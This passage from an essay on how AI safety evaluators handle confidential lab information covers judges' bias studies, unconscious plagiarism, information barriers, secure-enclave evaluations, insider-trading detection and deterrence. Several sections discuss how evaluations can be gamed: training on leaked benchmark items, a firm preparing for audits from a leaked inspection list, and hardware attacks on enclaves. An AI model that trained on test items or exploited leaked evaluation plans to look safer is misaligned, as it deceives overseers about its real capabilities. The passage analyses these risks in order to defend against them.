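In two cases, however, the judges did well at setting aside what they knew. In one, a robbery suspect had confessed after police refused him a lawyer. About 21% of the judges who excluded the confession still convicted him, compared with 18% of those who never saw it. In the other, judges who knew that a police search had uncovered drugs and a murder weapon were hardly more likely to approve the search. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may take more care over rulings that a higher court is likely to review, though they say this needs more evidence. The groups were too small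 to rule out a modest effect from knowing the information.

A researcher who chooses projects is in a similar position to a judge who sets damages. Many answers are defensible, and nobody checks how she reached hers. If the evaluator sets a target for her new team at Lab B, Lab A's score will probably raise it, even if she tries to ignore the score. She also has a motive to use what she knows, which the judges lacked, because her career at Lab B will go better if she chooses well. But the judges spent only a few minutes on invented cases, while a researcher can take weeks over a decision and give her reasons in writing. If the explanation about review is right, a colleague who examined those reasons might help her keep Lab A's information out of the decision.

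Some of the judges may have been able to ignore the information but chosen not to, because they thought using it led to a fairer result. Wistrich and colleagues doubt this, since it is hard to see why a sense of justice would make a judge award more when the plaintiff demanded a lot and less when the plaintiff demanded a little. Whether people can't ignore information or choose not to hardly matters to Lab A, because it loses its secret either way.

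### What helps jurors, and what doesn't

Jurors have less practice than judges, and researchers have studied them far more. Steblay and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with a total of 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and a judge's instruction to ignore it did not remove the effect. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, adapted from a brief against relying on such instructions, quotes the study's description of the remaining effect as "small" but "quite robust". An instruction may therefore help, but it cannot guarantee that jurors will disregard what they heard.

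Jurors were better at following instructions to disregard inadmissible evidence when the judge explained why it was inadmissible. Lab A could likewise tell an evaluator which facts are sensitive and why, instead of giving her a confidentiality clause that covers everything she hears.

A promise to disregard information may add little on its own. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested four ways of helping mock jurors ignore a murder defendant's old conviction. One was to have them commit, at the start, to disregarding any inadmissible evidence. None of the four had a significant effect alone. With all four together, the estimated chance of a not-guilty vote rose from 48% to 60%. In a second trial with 624 people, the combination worked better than an ordinary instruction only on a lenient statistical test, and the trial's four groups did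 not differ significantly overall. That trial was a poor test of any remedy because hearing about the old conviction had no clear effect on the jurors.

An evaluator, like a juror, may be swayed by information she is trying to set aside, even if she asks herself what she would have decided without it. In a 1989 paper on what they called the curse of knowledge, Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber tested whether people can disregard what they know. One group of students forecast companies' earnings from older financial data. Other students, who knew the actual earnings, were paid to predict the first group's forecasts accurately. Their predictions leaned towards the actual earnings, as if the first group could have known them. When informed students traded assets whose value depended on those forecasts, the bias fell by roughly half.

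This experiment applies to research more directly than the courtroom studies do. Suppose a colleague at Lab B proposes the training method that failed at Lab A, and the evaluator asks herself whether she would have doubted it anyway. She will tend to think its flaws were obvious, and she may believe she is using only her general skill and knowledge. Her answer is therefore poor evidence, and Lab B would do better to ask researchers who have not heard of Lab A's attempt.

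### Ideas that people mistake for their own

The evaluator will remember where she learned about the failed method, but she is less likely to remember which of her tricks for writing hard test tasks came from Lab A's engineers. Psychologists use the term cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, for mistaking another person's idea for one's own.

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy first tested this experimentally in 1989. Groups of four students took turns naming members of a category. Each student then tried to recall only their own examples, and afterwards to think of ones nobody had mentioned. According to a psychology text quoted by The Marginalian (2014), 75% of the students claimed at least one of another student's examples as their own, and 70% offered at least one old example as new. Most answers were still correct. Elliman (2009), in *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism*, puts the error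 rate at 9% when students had to give new examples.

*Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) found that people unintentionally plagiarised more often when they searched for words in a puzzle with a computer partner. People often don't notice these errors. Brédart, Lampinen and Defeldre found in *Phenomenal characteristics of cryptomnesia* (2003) that people were less confident about plagiarised answers than about correct ones, but still felt certain about many of the plagiarised ones.

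Elliman describes an experiment in which offering participants money to avoid plagiarism didn't prevent it. In the task that called for new ideas, 92% of them still repeated at least one old idea, and nobody earned the reward. People made fewer errors when experimenters told them to think carefully about where each idea had come from, and more when they had to hurry.

In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012), students in groups of four suggested unusual uses for objects such as a brick. They then improved some of the ideas, imagined others, and left the rest alone. A week later, they tried to recall their own ideas. For every 12 of other people's ideas that they had improved, they claimed about 1.4 as their own, compared with 0.5 for ideas they had imagined and 0.3 for ideas they had left alone. Improving an idea did not make them more likely to offer it as new, because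 they could tell they had come across it before.

An evaluator who spends three weeks refining a technique with Lab A's engineers is therefore likely to remember it as partly hers. She is less likely to remember a remark she overheard once as her own past work, but it may later occur to her as a new idea. Uses for a brick are much easier to confuse than research ideas, and the students had no notes. An evaluator can keep a dated record of what she knew before her visit and what Lab A showed her. The record won't stop her from mistaking Lab A's ideas for her own, but she can use it to check whether she has.

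### Copydex's honest mistake

English judges faced this problem before psychologists had tested it. In *Seager v Copydex* (1967), an inventor named Seager spent about a year discussing a carpet grip with Copydex, a company that wanted to sell it. During the talks he also described a second design, but the company showed no interest in it. After the talks failed, Copydex released a grip that closely resembled the second design, under a name Seager had suggested.

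The Court of Appeal accepted that Copydex's staff honestly believed the idea was their own. Lord Denning thought the similarities were too great for coincidence and concluded that the staff had used Seager's information unconsciously. The company was still liable, but it had to pay damages rather than stop selling the grip. In a second ruling in 1969, the court said the damages should depend on how inventive the idea was. If any competent consultant could have supplied it, Copydex would owe no more than a consultant's fee.

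In England, a person who can't help using confidential information may still have to pay for using it, which gives companies a reason to be careful about what they let their staff hear. But damages, like the payment Megarry later suggested in *Coco*, do little to help a source who wanted to keep her knowledge out of capabilities work.

### Prince Jefri and KPMG

In *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1999), the House of Lords tried to prevent the misuse of confidential information. Prince Jefri Bolkiah, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, had hired the accountants KPMG to help with a private lawsuit. More than 150 of the firm's staff worked on it and learned a great deal about his wealth. Soon afterwards, Brunei's government asked KPMG to help investigate an investment agency that the prince had once run. KPMG accepted, chose staff who said they had no confidential information about him, and set up an information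 barrier around the new job.

The Lords stopped KPMG from doing the work. Lord Millett held that a firm in this position must do more than take reasonable care. It must not pass on its former client's information or misuse it in any way, and it has to show that no real risk remains. The staff on the two jobs came from one department, where people were used to working together, and KPMG had set up the barrier specially for this work. Lord Millett did not accuse anyone there of planning to break a promise, but he thought a barrier should normally be an established part of how a firm is organised.

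METR's codenames and separate copies of its code come closer to what Lord Millett wanted than a promise would, because METR set them up as routine practice rather than for one client. But banks' barriers sometimes leak, and any barrier works only if the person who holds the secret is not the one who makes the decision. Wistrich and colleagues reached the same view about courts and recommended that the judge who hears the settlement talks should not try the case.

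The most basic barrier is need-to-know access, under which people see only what their task requires. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends it because evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another. The paper also suggests accounts that expire and a separation of duties, so that no single evaluator sees everything.

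Companies that plan to merge use a stricter arrangement called a clean team. Competition law limits what rivals can tell each other before a deal closes, but they need to compare prices and customers to know whether the deal makes sense. A few outside advisers, or employees who don't set prices, study both companies' data and give the executives only totals and conclusions. If the deal fails, the executives have not learned anything they would have to ignore. An AI company could let a clean team read its training records and answer predetermined questions for the evaluators who write the public report.

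Software companies have gone further by using what they call a clean room. In the 1980s, firms that wanted to make computers compatible with IBM's had one group of engineers study IBM's code and describe what it did. A second group, who had never seen the code, wrote a new version from the description. The firms found this worth the trouble for a large enough product, although it is close to the rediscovery that Megarry thought absurdly artificial in *Coco*.

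### FrontierMath

AI companies face a similar problem, because a model that has trained on a test will score too well on it. In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a collection of hundreds of original and very hard mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%.

Around the same time, it became public that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who announced Mechanize three months later, admitted that Epoch should have been more open and said that its contract had kept it from disclosing OpenAI's role earlier. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. According to Besiroglu, it had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Epoch also withheld the solutions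 to about 50 problems so that it could check for itself.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. The public version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had tested a different version in December, under different conditions. The gap between the two results is therefore weak evidence of a breach.

Even a company that kept its promise not to train on the test could gain from having the problems. Its researchers could read them, notice which branches of mathematics came up most, and collect more training material in those areas. They might not even realise why they had chosen those areas. If the company made a broader promise that covered this use too, it would face the difficulties that the judges had.

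Evaluators now rely more on withholding tests from companies. SecureBio keeps a private set of tasks for each of its evaluations and shares it with nobody outside the organisation. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the private ones, the shared ones have probably leaked. SecureBio also puts unique strings of text in its tasks so it can search for leaks. It gives companies only overall scores, which don't reveal which tasks to work on. Companies may not train on any of the material, but SecureBio says its procedures protect against harmful misuse even if a company breaks that term.

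But if the evaluator has to run a held-out test set on the company's own computers, the company can read every prompt she sends to the unreleased model. After one use, she again depends on the company's promise.

### A test that neither side can read

Google and several partners describe a way around this in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). They tested Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer meant to keep its contents secret even from the machine's operator. AVERI, an institute that works on independent checks of AI, ran the evaluation with prompts from MLCommons, a group that publishes AI benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts.

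The procedure has seven steps:

1. The model's owner prepares its weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and any scoring code.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and checks that this is the software they agreed on.
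4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can give the other a fake model or fake test to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real material in encrypted form. It may black out secret parts of its code, provided that those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Each side reads what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
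7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever the two sides have chosen.

The fingerprint in the third step matters most. The chip signs it with a key that depends on secrets the manufacturer built into the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for the key. If someone swapped in software that copied the prompts, the fingerprint would change and the evaluator would refuse to upload anything.

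| What is secret | Who should not see it | What that side's secrecy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts and the model's answers | Google | The chips, Google's verification service and Google code that AVERI could not fully inspect |
| The model's weights | AVERI and MLCommons | The chips, and test code that cannot copy the weights out |
| Parts of Google's code | AVERI and MLCommons | The chips, and Google's choice of what to reveal |

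AVERI had to trust Google more than planned. It accepted that it could not check all the code, because rewriting the model to use only open software would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and confirm that they get an identical copy, and Google's own service checked the signed fingerprint. The general argument for enclaves is that a cloud provider and a chip maker are unlikely to conspire against a customer, but here the cloud provider was also the company that was not supposed to see the prompts.

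The chips can also be attacked. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, a way to extract secret keys from current enclaves by attaching cheap equipment to a server's memory. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a cloud provider has.

The evaluation still gave stronger protection than a verbal promise. Google would have had to tamper with its own systems to read the prompts, whereas under an ordinary arrangement it receives them automatically. Trask and colleagues say that the method needs little extra computing and that legal agreements and code review now take most of the effort. They have not yet tried it on the largest models, which need many linked machines. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was small and already public, so neither side was risking its most valuable secrets.

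An enclave also leaves one of the evaluator's original problems unsolved, because evaluators still learn what the model can do. AVERI's staff had to decrypt the model's answers and judge them. If the model had been unreleased, they would have left with the same kind of knowledge as the evaluator who saw Lab A's score, and only a promise would have kept them from using it.

### Inspectors that can be erased

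Unlike people, software can delete information on command. Matthew Stephenson and colleagues build on this difference in *NDAI Agreements* (2025), which is about an old problem in selling ideas. An investor won't pay for an invention without seeing it, but may not need to pay after seeing it.

In their proposal, the inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into an enclave. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, the investor's agent judges what it is worth, and the two bargain. If they agree, the enclave releases the idea and the payment together. If they don't, it erases everything, and the investor learns only that there was no deal. Stephenson and colleagues show in a mathematical model that this can remove the inventor's reason to hold back, as long as the idea isn't worth more than the enclave can safely protect. Because agents make mistakes, they also cap what the investor's agent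 may spend and set a minimum that the inventor's agent may accept.

A safety evaluator could use the same approach. Her agent might read all of Lab A's training records inside an enclave and report only whether Lab A had run the safety tests it claimed. She would never learn about the failed method, so she would have nothing to set aside when she moved to Lab B.

The method works best for questions that she can write down beforehand and that have short answers. A long report could reveal Lab A's secrets, and if Lab A has to approve the report first, the old argument about redactions starts again. Lab A could also plant misleading text in its records to fool the agent, and once the enclave had erased everything, nobody could find out why the agent reached its answer. The most capable agents run on models from the leading AI companies, so she might have to inspect Lab A with a model built by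 Lab A or one of its rivals.

### The evaluator who works in the building

These barriers all work by keeping a secret from people who could misuse it, but an embedded assessment requires giving such people access. Nobody could have told an agent in an enclave to look for the software setting that METR's employee found at Anthropic, because nobody knew the setting mattered. A clean team could have kept what he learned from the rest of METR, but the team's own members would still have learned it.

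Need-to-know access helps a little. Anthropic can withhold its training methods from someone evaluating its monitoring system, so that she has less to ignore. But if she watches how engineers get good work out of AI agents, she will learn how they do it. She will pick up habits as well as facts, and nobody can erase them when she leaves, the way an enclave erases an agent.

For that kind of knowledge, the remaining choices are to impose a cooling-off period that restricts where she works for a time, or to accept that she will use it. For the rest, Lab A should ask only for promises she can keep. She can refuse to bet, keep a dated record of the techniques she saw, and stay out of decisions at Lab B about a few named subjects. If she promises that the visit will not affect her judgement, neither she nor Lab A will ever know whether she has kept her word.

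## How often misuse is detected and punished

An honest evaluator will keep a promise even if nobody checks. Whether others keep theirs depends largely on the chance of being caught, which nobody has measured for AI safety researchers. The best evidence comes from share trading, where brokers record every transaction and regulators search the records for signs of misuse. If regulators miss most misuse there, a safety group with no investigators should expect to miss a larger share.

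### Trading before takeovers

The SEC prosecutes about 50 insider-trading cases a year. Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, tried to estimate how many it misses. They collected 453 American cases involving announcements between 1996 and 2016, 365 about takeovers and 88 about quarterly earnings. They compared these announcements with the many others that led to no prosecution.

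Nobody can count undetected cases, so Patel and Putniņš fitted two equations together. One estimates the chance that somebody traded illegally before an announcement, based on facts a trader could weigh in advance, such as how easy the shares are to buy and sell. The other estimates the chance that regulators caught and prosecuted the trading, based partly on facts that emerged later, such as a jump in volume on the last day before the news. Those later facts can't have influenced the decision to trade, so they help show whether prosecutions are rare because few people trade illegally or because regulators catch few of those who do.

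By this estimate, somebody traded illegally before about one in five takeovers and one in 20 earnings announcements, and regulators had roughly a 14% chance of catching it. The paper's takeover figures also support a higher rate, because prosecutors brought cases over 5.4% of takeovers, or about 28% of those estimated to involve illegal trading. Part of the gap may arise because the 14% is an average over all takeovers, including the many where insider trading was unlikely. If the model is sound, regulators catch between about 14% and 28% of cases.

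The model might not be sound. If some kind of insider trading is never prosecuted, it would not appear in the data, and the true detection rate would be lower than the estimate. The estimate also does not distinguish trading that regulators never noticed from trading they noticed and dropped. From 2003 onwards, American authorities made between 776 and 980 informal inquiries a year into suspected insider trading that they did not prosecute.

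In *Informed Options Trading prior to Takeover Announcements* (2017), Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam started with suspicious options trades and checked how many led to a lawsuit. Options give the holder a right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price, and can bring very large gains if the share price jumps. Of 1,859 American takeovers between 1996 and 2012, 467 had abnormally heavy options trading in the target company during the 30 days before the announcement.

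The researchers then checked each deal for innocent explanations. News or rumours could account for only 40 of the 467, and registered company insiders had reported no options trades in those 30 days. After they removed every deal with a plausible public explanation, 236 remained. The SEC had sued over 24 of these, or about 10%, compared with about 8% of all the takeovers in the sample, so suspicious options trading hardly raised the odds of a lawsuit.

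Some of the 236 deals may not have involved illegal trading. The statistical test would flag about 5% of deals by chance, which is around 90 of the 1,859, and some of those probably survived the later checks. In IR Impact's *Shining a light on insider trading during M&A* (2014), Augustin also acknowledged that some traders may have made educated guesses or had permission to trade, and that the study counted only public civil cases.

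### Where regulators look less closely

Top executives and directors have to publish their trades in their own company's shares, but the executives just below them usually don't. Hvide and Nielsen (2022), in *Flying below the radar*, matched trades on the Oslo Stock Exchange from 1997 to 2014 with each investor's employer and job. Unlike the people who had to publish, the lower executives did unusually well when they bought their own company's shares. The final version, *Flying Below the Radar* (2026), puts their advantage at 0.5 to 1 percentage point in the month after a purchase.

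They had no such success with other companies' shares, so they weren't simply good investors. People who joined a listed company also traded its shares better after they arrived than in the year before. These averages can't show that any particular trade was illegal, but they suggest that having to publish trades deters people. An outside evaluator is in the same position as the lower executives, because nobody publishes her trades either.

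Mehta, Reeb and Zhao, in *Shadow Trading*, looked for signs that insiders use one company's secrets to trade in its competitors and business partners, as a jury found Matthew Panuwat had done. In American data from 1997 to 2011, suspicious trading in a linked company rose before the first company announced its earnings, and rose more when the news was bigger. They estimated the profit from a single episode at between $139,400 and $678,000.

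People also seem to have shifted to trading they thought nobody was monitoring. After three bursts of press coverage of insider-trading prosecutions, signs of ordinary insider trading fell and shadow trading rose. Suspicious trading in linked companies also rose, by 8.6% to 20% relative to a comparison group, when state courts adopted the inevitable-disclosure doctrine, which makes it harder to take a job with a competitor. However, that test covered changes in only six states. A long cooling-off period might likewise tempt a few evaluators to bet on information they could no longer use at work.

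Mehta and colleagues relied on market measures such as short sales and options volume, and did not observe who was trading. They also read the policies of 267 companies and found less shadow trading at the 53% that prohibited it. Those companies may already have had more careful staff, so the policies may not explain the whole difference. Still, this is some evidence that a ban would help, and Lab A would need to add only one sentence to a contract.

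### Banks that trade on what borrowers tell them

METR uses an information barrier to keep its researchers from learning about models they aren't working on. Banks have used such barriers for much longer, and in Germany the barriers allow them to trade shares in companies they lend to.

Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2026), in *Know Your Customer*, tested whether the barriers work. They matched the central bank's loan records with the market regulator's record of trades from 2012 to 2017 by banks licensed in Germany. They then examined about 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events. A bank that traded at random would get the direction right both before and after an event 25% of the time. The banks did so 25.7% of the time overall. For unscheduled news that moved the share price by more than 2%, the chance of getting both right was 6.2 percentage points higher when the bank was a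 main lender to the company.

Expertise probably doesn't explain the difference, though a bank presumably understands a company it lends to well. The advantage disappeared once the lending ended, and expertise doesn't vanish that quickly. Banks also traded well in companies they had never lent to when the news involved one of their borrowers too, as in a merger or joint venture, but they showed no special skill with those companies at other times.

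The trading patterns suggest that some of this was deliberate. Lenders built their positions through many small trades, which attract less notice. Their advantage also disappeared for events that moved the price by more than 10%, and almost all of the cases in the regulator's annual reports involved events of that size. A bank made roughly €400,000 in extra trading profit per borrower per quarter.

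Haselmann and colleagues could not observe communication inside the banks, so they inferred the flow of information from the trades. Loan officers may have talked to traders. The information may also have passed through risk managers, who by law must look at lending and trading together. If a risk manager hears that a borrower is in trouble and cuts the trading desk's limit for the borrower's shares, the traders can guess why. A testing group with separate teams at two AI companies would have the same weakness if one person supervised both teams.

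### What scientists admit

The nearest thing to a measurement of misuse in research is a 2002 survey of scientists with grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reported in *Scientists behaving badly* (Martinson, Anderson and de Vries, 2005). Of the 3,247 scientists who gave usable replies, about 55 (1.7%) admitted that in the previous three years they had used confidential information without authorisation in connection with their own research. The figure was 2.4% among mid-career scientists and 0.8% among early-career scientists.

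The true rate may well be higher. Roughly half of the scientists who received the questionnaire didn't return it, and those with something to hide had the most reason not to. Scientists also couldn't report a use they hadn't noticed. But some of the 55 may have done nothing seriously wrong. NIH's *Ethical Ambiguities* (2006) observed that such a use is plagiarism in some situations but not others, and criticised Martinson's team for not publishing the survey questions. Dagani (2005), in *Naughty Scientists*, similarly complained that the survey's vague wording could lead scientists to confess to acceptable conduct.

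Martinson and colleagues asked scientists what they had done but not whether they had been caught, so the survey gives no detection rate. It does suggest that this kind of misuse is uncommon but does occur among people with no obvious financial incentive.

### A drug trial, a list of audits and a tax law

Three cases show how misuse by people in advisory or oversight roles has been discovered. Sidney Gilman, a neurologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the committee monitoring the safety of an Alzheimer's drug that Elan and Wyeth were testing. He also advised investors for about $1,000 an hour through an expert network, a firm that introduces investors to specialists. One of the investors he advised was Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at a unit of the hedge fund SAC Capital.

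In July 2008 Gilman received the trial's disappointing results so that he could present them at a conference at the end of the month. He told Martoma about them before the conference. SAC sold shares in the two companies worth roughly $700 million and then bet against both. Elan's share price fell by about 40% when the results came out, and SAC made or saved around $275 million.

The well-timed trades attracted regulators' attention, and phone records helped investigators connect Martoma with Gilman. Prosecutors charged Martoma in November 2012, more than four years after the trades. A jury convicted him in 2014, and the judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and made him forfeit his bonus of more than $9 million. SAC pleaded guilty to insider trading, in a case that covered much more than this drug, and agreed to penalties of $1.8 billion. Prosecutors agreed not to charge Gilman in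 return for his testimony, and he paid about $234,000. Gilman had been advising Martoma since 2006, so one more conversation between them would hardly have stood out without SAC's enormous trades.

The KPMG case is closer to AI evaluation because the misuse helped the company under inspection. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects a sample of each large firm's audits and keeps its choices secret so that the firm can't improve the files beforehand. KPMG had been doing badly in these inspections, and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the regulator. He brought confidential documents with him, including a list of audits due for inspection, and later obtained more from people still working at the regulator. KPMG staff used a list to review and improve their files before the inspectors arrived.

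The scheme lasted nearly two years. In February 2017 a KPMG partner reported the leak after learning that the regulator would inspect one of her audits, and the firm informed the authorities. Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle this matter and a separate one, in which its auditors had cheated on training exams. A jury convicted a senior KPMG partner and an employee of the regulator, who received prison sentences of about a year or less. Courts vacated both convictions after a ruling in another case that a government agency's confidential plans were not property under the federal fraud statutes.

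If an evaluator told Lab A which tests she planned to run, or joined Lab A and brought the list with her, outsiders might notice only that its models had become safer. Lab A would have no reason to complain, so the public would depend on a colleague to report the leak, as it did at KPMG.

In Australia, the Treasury consulted Peter Collins, a tax partner at PwC, about new laws to stop multinational companies from avoiding tax. He signed confidentiality agreements but passed details to colleagues, who used them to sell companies ways around the rules. One of the laws took effect in January 2016, and that year the Australian Taxation Office noticed that some companies had rearranged their affairs suspiciously quickly. It spent years trying to get documents from PwC, which claimed legal privilege over many of them.

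The Tax Practitioners Board, which registers tax advisers, removed Collins from its register in late 2022 and barred him from reapplying for two years. It ordered PwC to train its staff on conflicts of interest. The Australian Financial Review made the case public in January 2023, about seven years after the Taxation Office first had suspicions. The publicity harmed PwC far more than the board's penalty did. Parliament published internal emails that May, PwC's chief executive in Australia resigned, and the firm sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

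In all three cases somebody passed the information on, so investigators could look for calls or emails, and other people knew enough to report it. An evaluator who uses Lab A's secrets without telling anyone creates no such evidence. All three breaches were also eventually detected, so they may suggest that breaches come to light faster than they usually do.

### Why a new company leaves fewer traces

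Regulators catch insider traders largely by comparing the trading just before news comes out with normal trading in the same share, and they can see who bought. Surveillance software can flag an unusual pattern within days, and an investigator can then check whether the same person traded that way at other times.

An investigator has very little to compare a new company against. Most founders start only one or two companies, so they have no normal pattern of doing so. There may be no date on which a founder's inside knowledge became public, since Lab A might keep its failed method secret indefinitely. Her profits arrive years later and depend on her skill, her investors and luck as well as on what she knew. If she saved six months by avoiding the failed method, outsiders would see only a start-up that was doing well.

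Haselmann and colleagues could compare a bank's trades in a company's shares when the bank was lending to that company and when it was not. The evaluator's case allows no such comparison, because nobody can find out how her company would have done if she had never visited Lab A.

There would still be some evidence, including the company's registration date and Lab A's access logs. Early investor pitches, job advertisements and code could show what the founder planned and when. But most of her company's records would be private, and Lab A would probably have to sue to get them. A judge may dismiss the suit before Lab A gets the records if it can't describe specific misuse, as happened when xAI sued OpenAI.

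### The dispute over Claude's enzyme

Even with good records, two people who reach the same result may disagree about where it came from. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had discovered an enzyme system similar to CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. About 950 AI agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases. When CNN reported on the dispute in October, nobody had yet worked out what the system does.

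In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by a team at the University of Copenhagen, where he had done his doctoral research. The team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of copying it deliberately. He thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than the company had suggested.

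According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic had already said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. If both statements are correct, information from Copenhagen could not have contributed to the discovery by either of the two most direct routes.

The similarity alone can't show whether anyone misused confidential information. Two competent groups that search similar data for similar enzymes may well find the same one. But someone who helped direct Anthropic's search could also have picked up a useful hint elsewhere, perhaps without remembering it. Nobody has published evidence that this happened.

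Complete, dated logs of what people told the agents would help, as would dated records from Copenhagen. An outside team could also repeat the search with neutral instructions. If the agents found the enzyme system again, independent discovery would be more plausible, although the repeat couldn't prove what happened the first time. A shared mistake would be more revealing than a shared correct answer, because groups studying the same enzyme should agree on the facts but would rarely make the same odd error.

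In this dispute a company is answering questions about outsiders' information, but an evaluator could easily end up in the same position. If Lab A accused her of building a product on its ideas, she could deny it and describe her precautions. But without dated notes from before her visit, she could hardly prove that an idea had not come from the lab.

### How many accusations would be right

Suppose a testing group checks its former evaluators for misuse, perhaps by comparing their new projects with what they saw at the labs. Nobody has built a reliable test of this kind, so the numbers here are invented. Assume 5% of evaluators misuse information, and the test flags 60% of those who do and 10% of those who don't.

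Among 1,000 evaluators, 50 would be guilty and 950 innocent. The test would flag 30 of the guilty (60% of 50) and 95 of the innocent (10% of 950). Only 30 of the 125 people flagged, or 24%, would be guilty, and the test would miss the other 20 guilty people.

The result depends heavily on how common misuse is and how often the test raises a false alarm:

| Share who misuse information | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
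|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 24% |
| 1.7%, the share who admitted misuse to Martinson and colleagues | 60% | 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 76% |

The group could investigate only people flagged by two separate tests. If both tests had the original error rates and their mistakes were unrelated, about 65% of the people flagged twice would be guilty. But the group would then miss 32 of the 50 guilty people instead of 20.

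False accusations would do a lot of damage in a field as small as AI evaluation. The original test would flag about five out of 40 evaluators, and probably only one of the five would be guilty. If the labs refused to work with any of them, four innocent people could lose their careers. A suspicious resemblance between an evaluator's new project and Lab A's work is therefore a good reason to ask for her notes, but not to accuse her in public.

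### How large a penalty would have to be

In the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, which Patel and Putniņš also draw on, a person breaks a rule when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. The expected penalty is *p* × *F*, where *p* is the chance of punishment and *F* is everything the offender loses when punished, including any gain she has to give back. The rule therefore deters her only if *F* is greater than *G* / *p*, where *G* is the gain.

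With a 15% chance of punishment, the penalty has to exceed about 6.7 times the gain. An evaluator who could make $10,000 by betting on a release date would have to risk losing more than about $66,700. At the 28% rate implied by the takeover figures, the multiple falls to about 3.6, and at 5% it rises to 20.

American law allows smaller financial penalties than this. In a civil insider-trading case, a court can order a trader to return the profit and pay a penalty of up to three times that amount, bringing the total to four times the gain. That would be enough to deter a purely calculating person if the chance of punishment were 28%, but not if it were 15%. For wilful trade-secret theft, the total can reach three times the loss or gain, which would be enough only if the chance of punishment were above a third.

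Most people have more than money to lose. Martoma went to prison, and an evaluator who cheated might never work in the field again, which could outweigh a $10,000 bet many times over. But people respond to the risk they believe they face, and some underestimate it. Long delays weaken the threat further, because people easily discount a penalty that may come four or seven years later.

Fines would be least useful against someone who used confidential information to found a company. If the information earned her $50 million and the chance of punishment were 15%, a fine would have to exceed $330 million to deter her, which is more than she could pay. The real chance is probably much lower than 15%, because founding a company leaves much less evidence of misuse than making a trade does.

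It may be easier to raise the chance of detection than the penalty. In 2010 the SEC began to offer rewards to people who report violations, and Patel and Putniņš estimate that this roughly tripled the chance that insider trading ahead of earnings announcements would be caught. Other things changed in those years too, so the rewards may not explain the whole increase. But the KPMG case also ended because of a report from inside. A testing group could tell its staff and the labs whom to contact about suspected misuse, and promise to protect anyone who reports it in good faith.

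The group could also require evaluators to declare their share trades and bets to it, since the Norwegian executives who had to publish their trades did not do unusually well on them. This would take an honest evaluator a few minutes a month. It would not stop an evaluator from using what she knows about the failed method at Lab B, because she could do that without making a trade or bet she would have to declare.

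## Whether limits on use lead people to share more

Leong's argument for a norm depends on the claim that people tell forecasters and evaluators more when they trust them not to exploit the information. Nobody seems to have tested this in AI safety. The closest evidence comes from chefs and steel engineers, who give valuable know-how to competitors and rarely sue when someone abuses it.

### What chefs tell each other

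The law barely protects recipes, even famous ones that draw customers to a restaurant. Copyright doesn't cover the ingredients or the method, few recipes are novel enough for a patent, and chefs think a trade-secret suit is too much trouble. In *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems*, Fauchart and von Hippel (2008) studied what leading French chefs rely on instead. They interviewed ten chefs, then sent a questionnaire to 485 recognised by the Michelin guide and received 94 usable replies.

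The same three rules came up in every interview. A chef must not copy a colleague's recipe exactly, even if anyone could work it out from public information. He must not pass on a secret a colleague has told him unless the colleague agrees, and he must credit whoever created a recipe. The rule against copying is a mild limit on use, because a chef may still borrow the idea and make something new from it.

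Chefs punish offenders by gossiping about them and refusing to answer their questions in future. The refusal matters because chefs often need each other's help. About 90% of respondents had received at least one request for recipe information in the past year.

To find out whether chefs enforce the rules, Fauchart and von Hippel asked each of them about the last request he had granted and the last he had refused. Chefs were significantly more likely to help colleagues they expected not to copy the recipe exactly, and colleagues they expected to give credit. They also tended to help those they trusted to keep the secret, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference between the results is too small to show that chefs worry more about copying than about leaks, but the results suggest that a promise of secrecy wouldn't have satisfied all of them.

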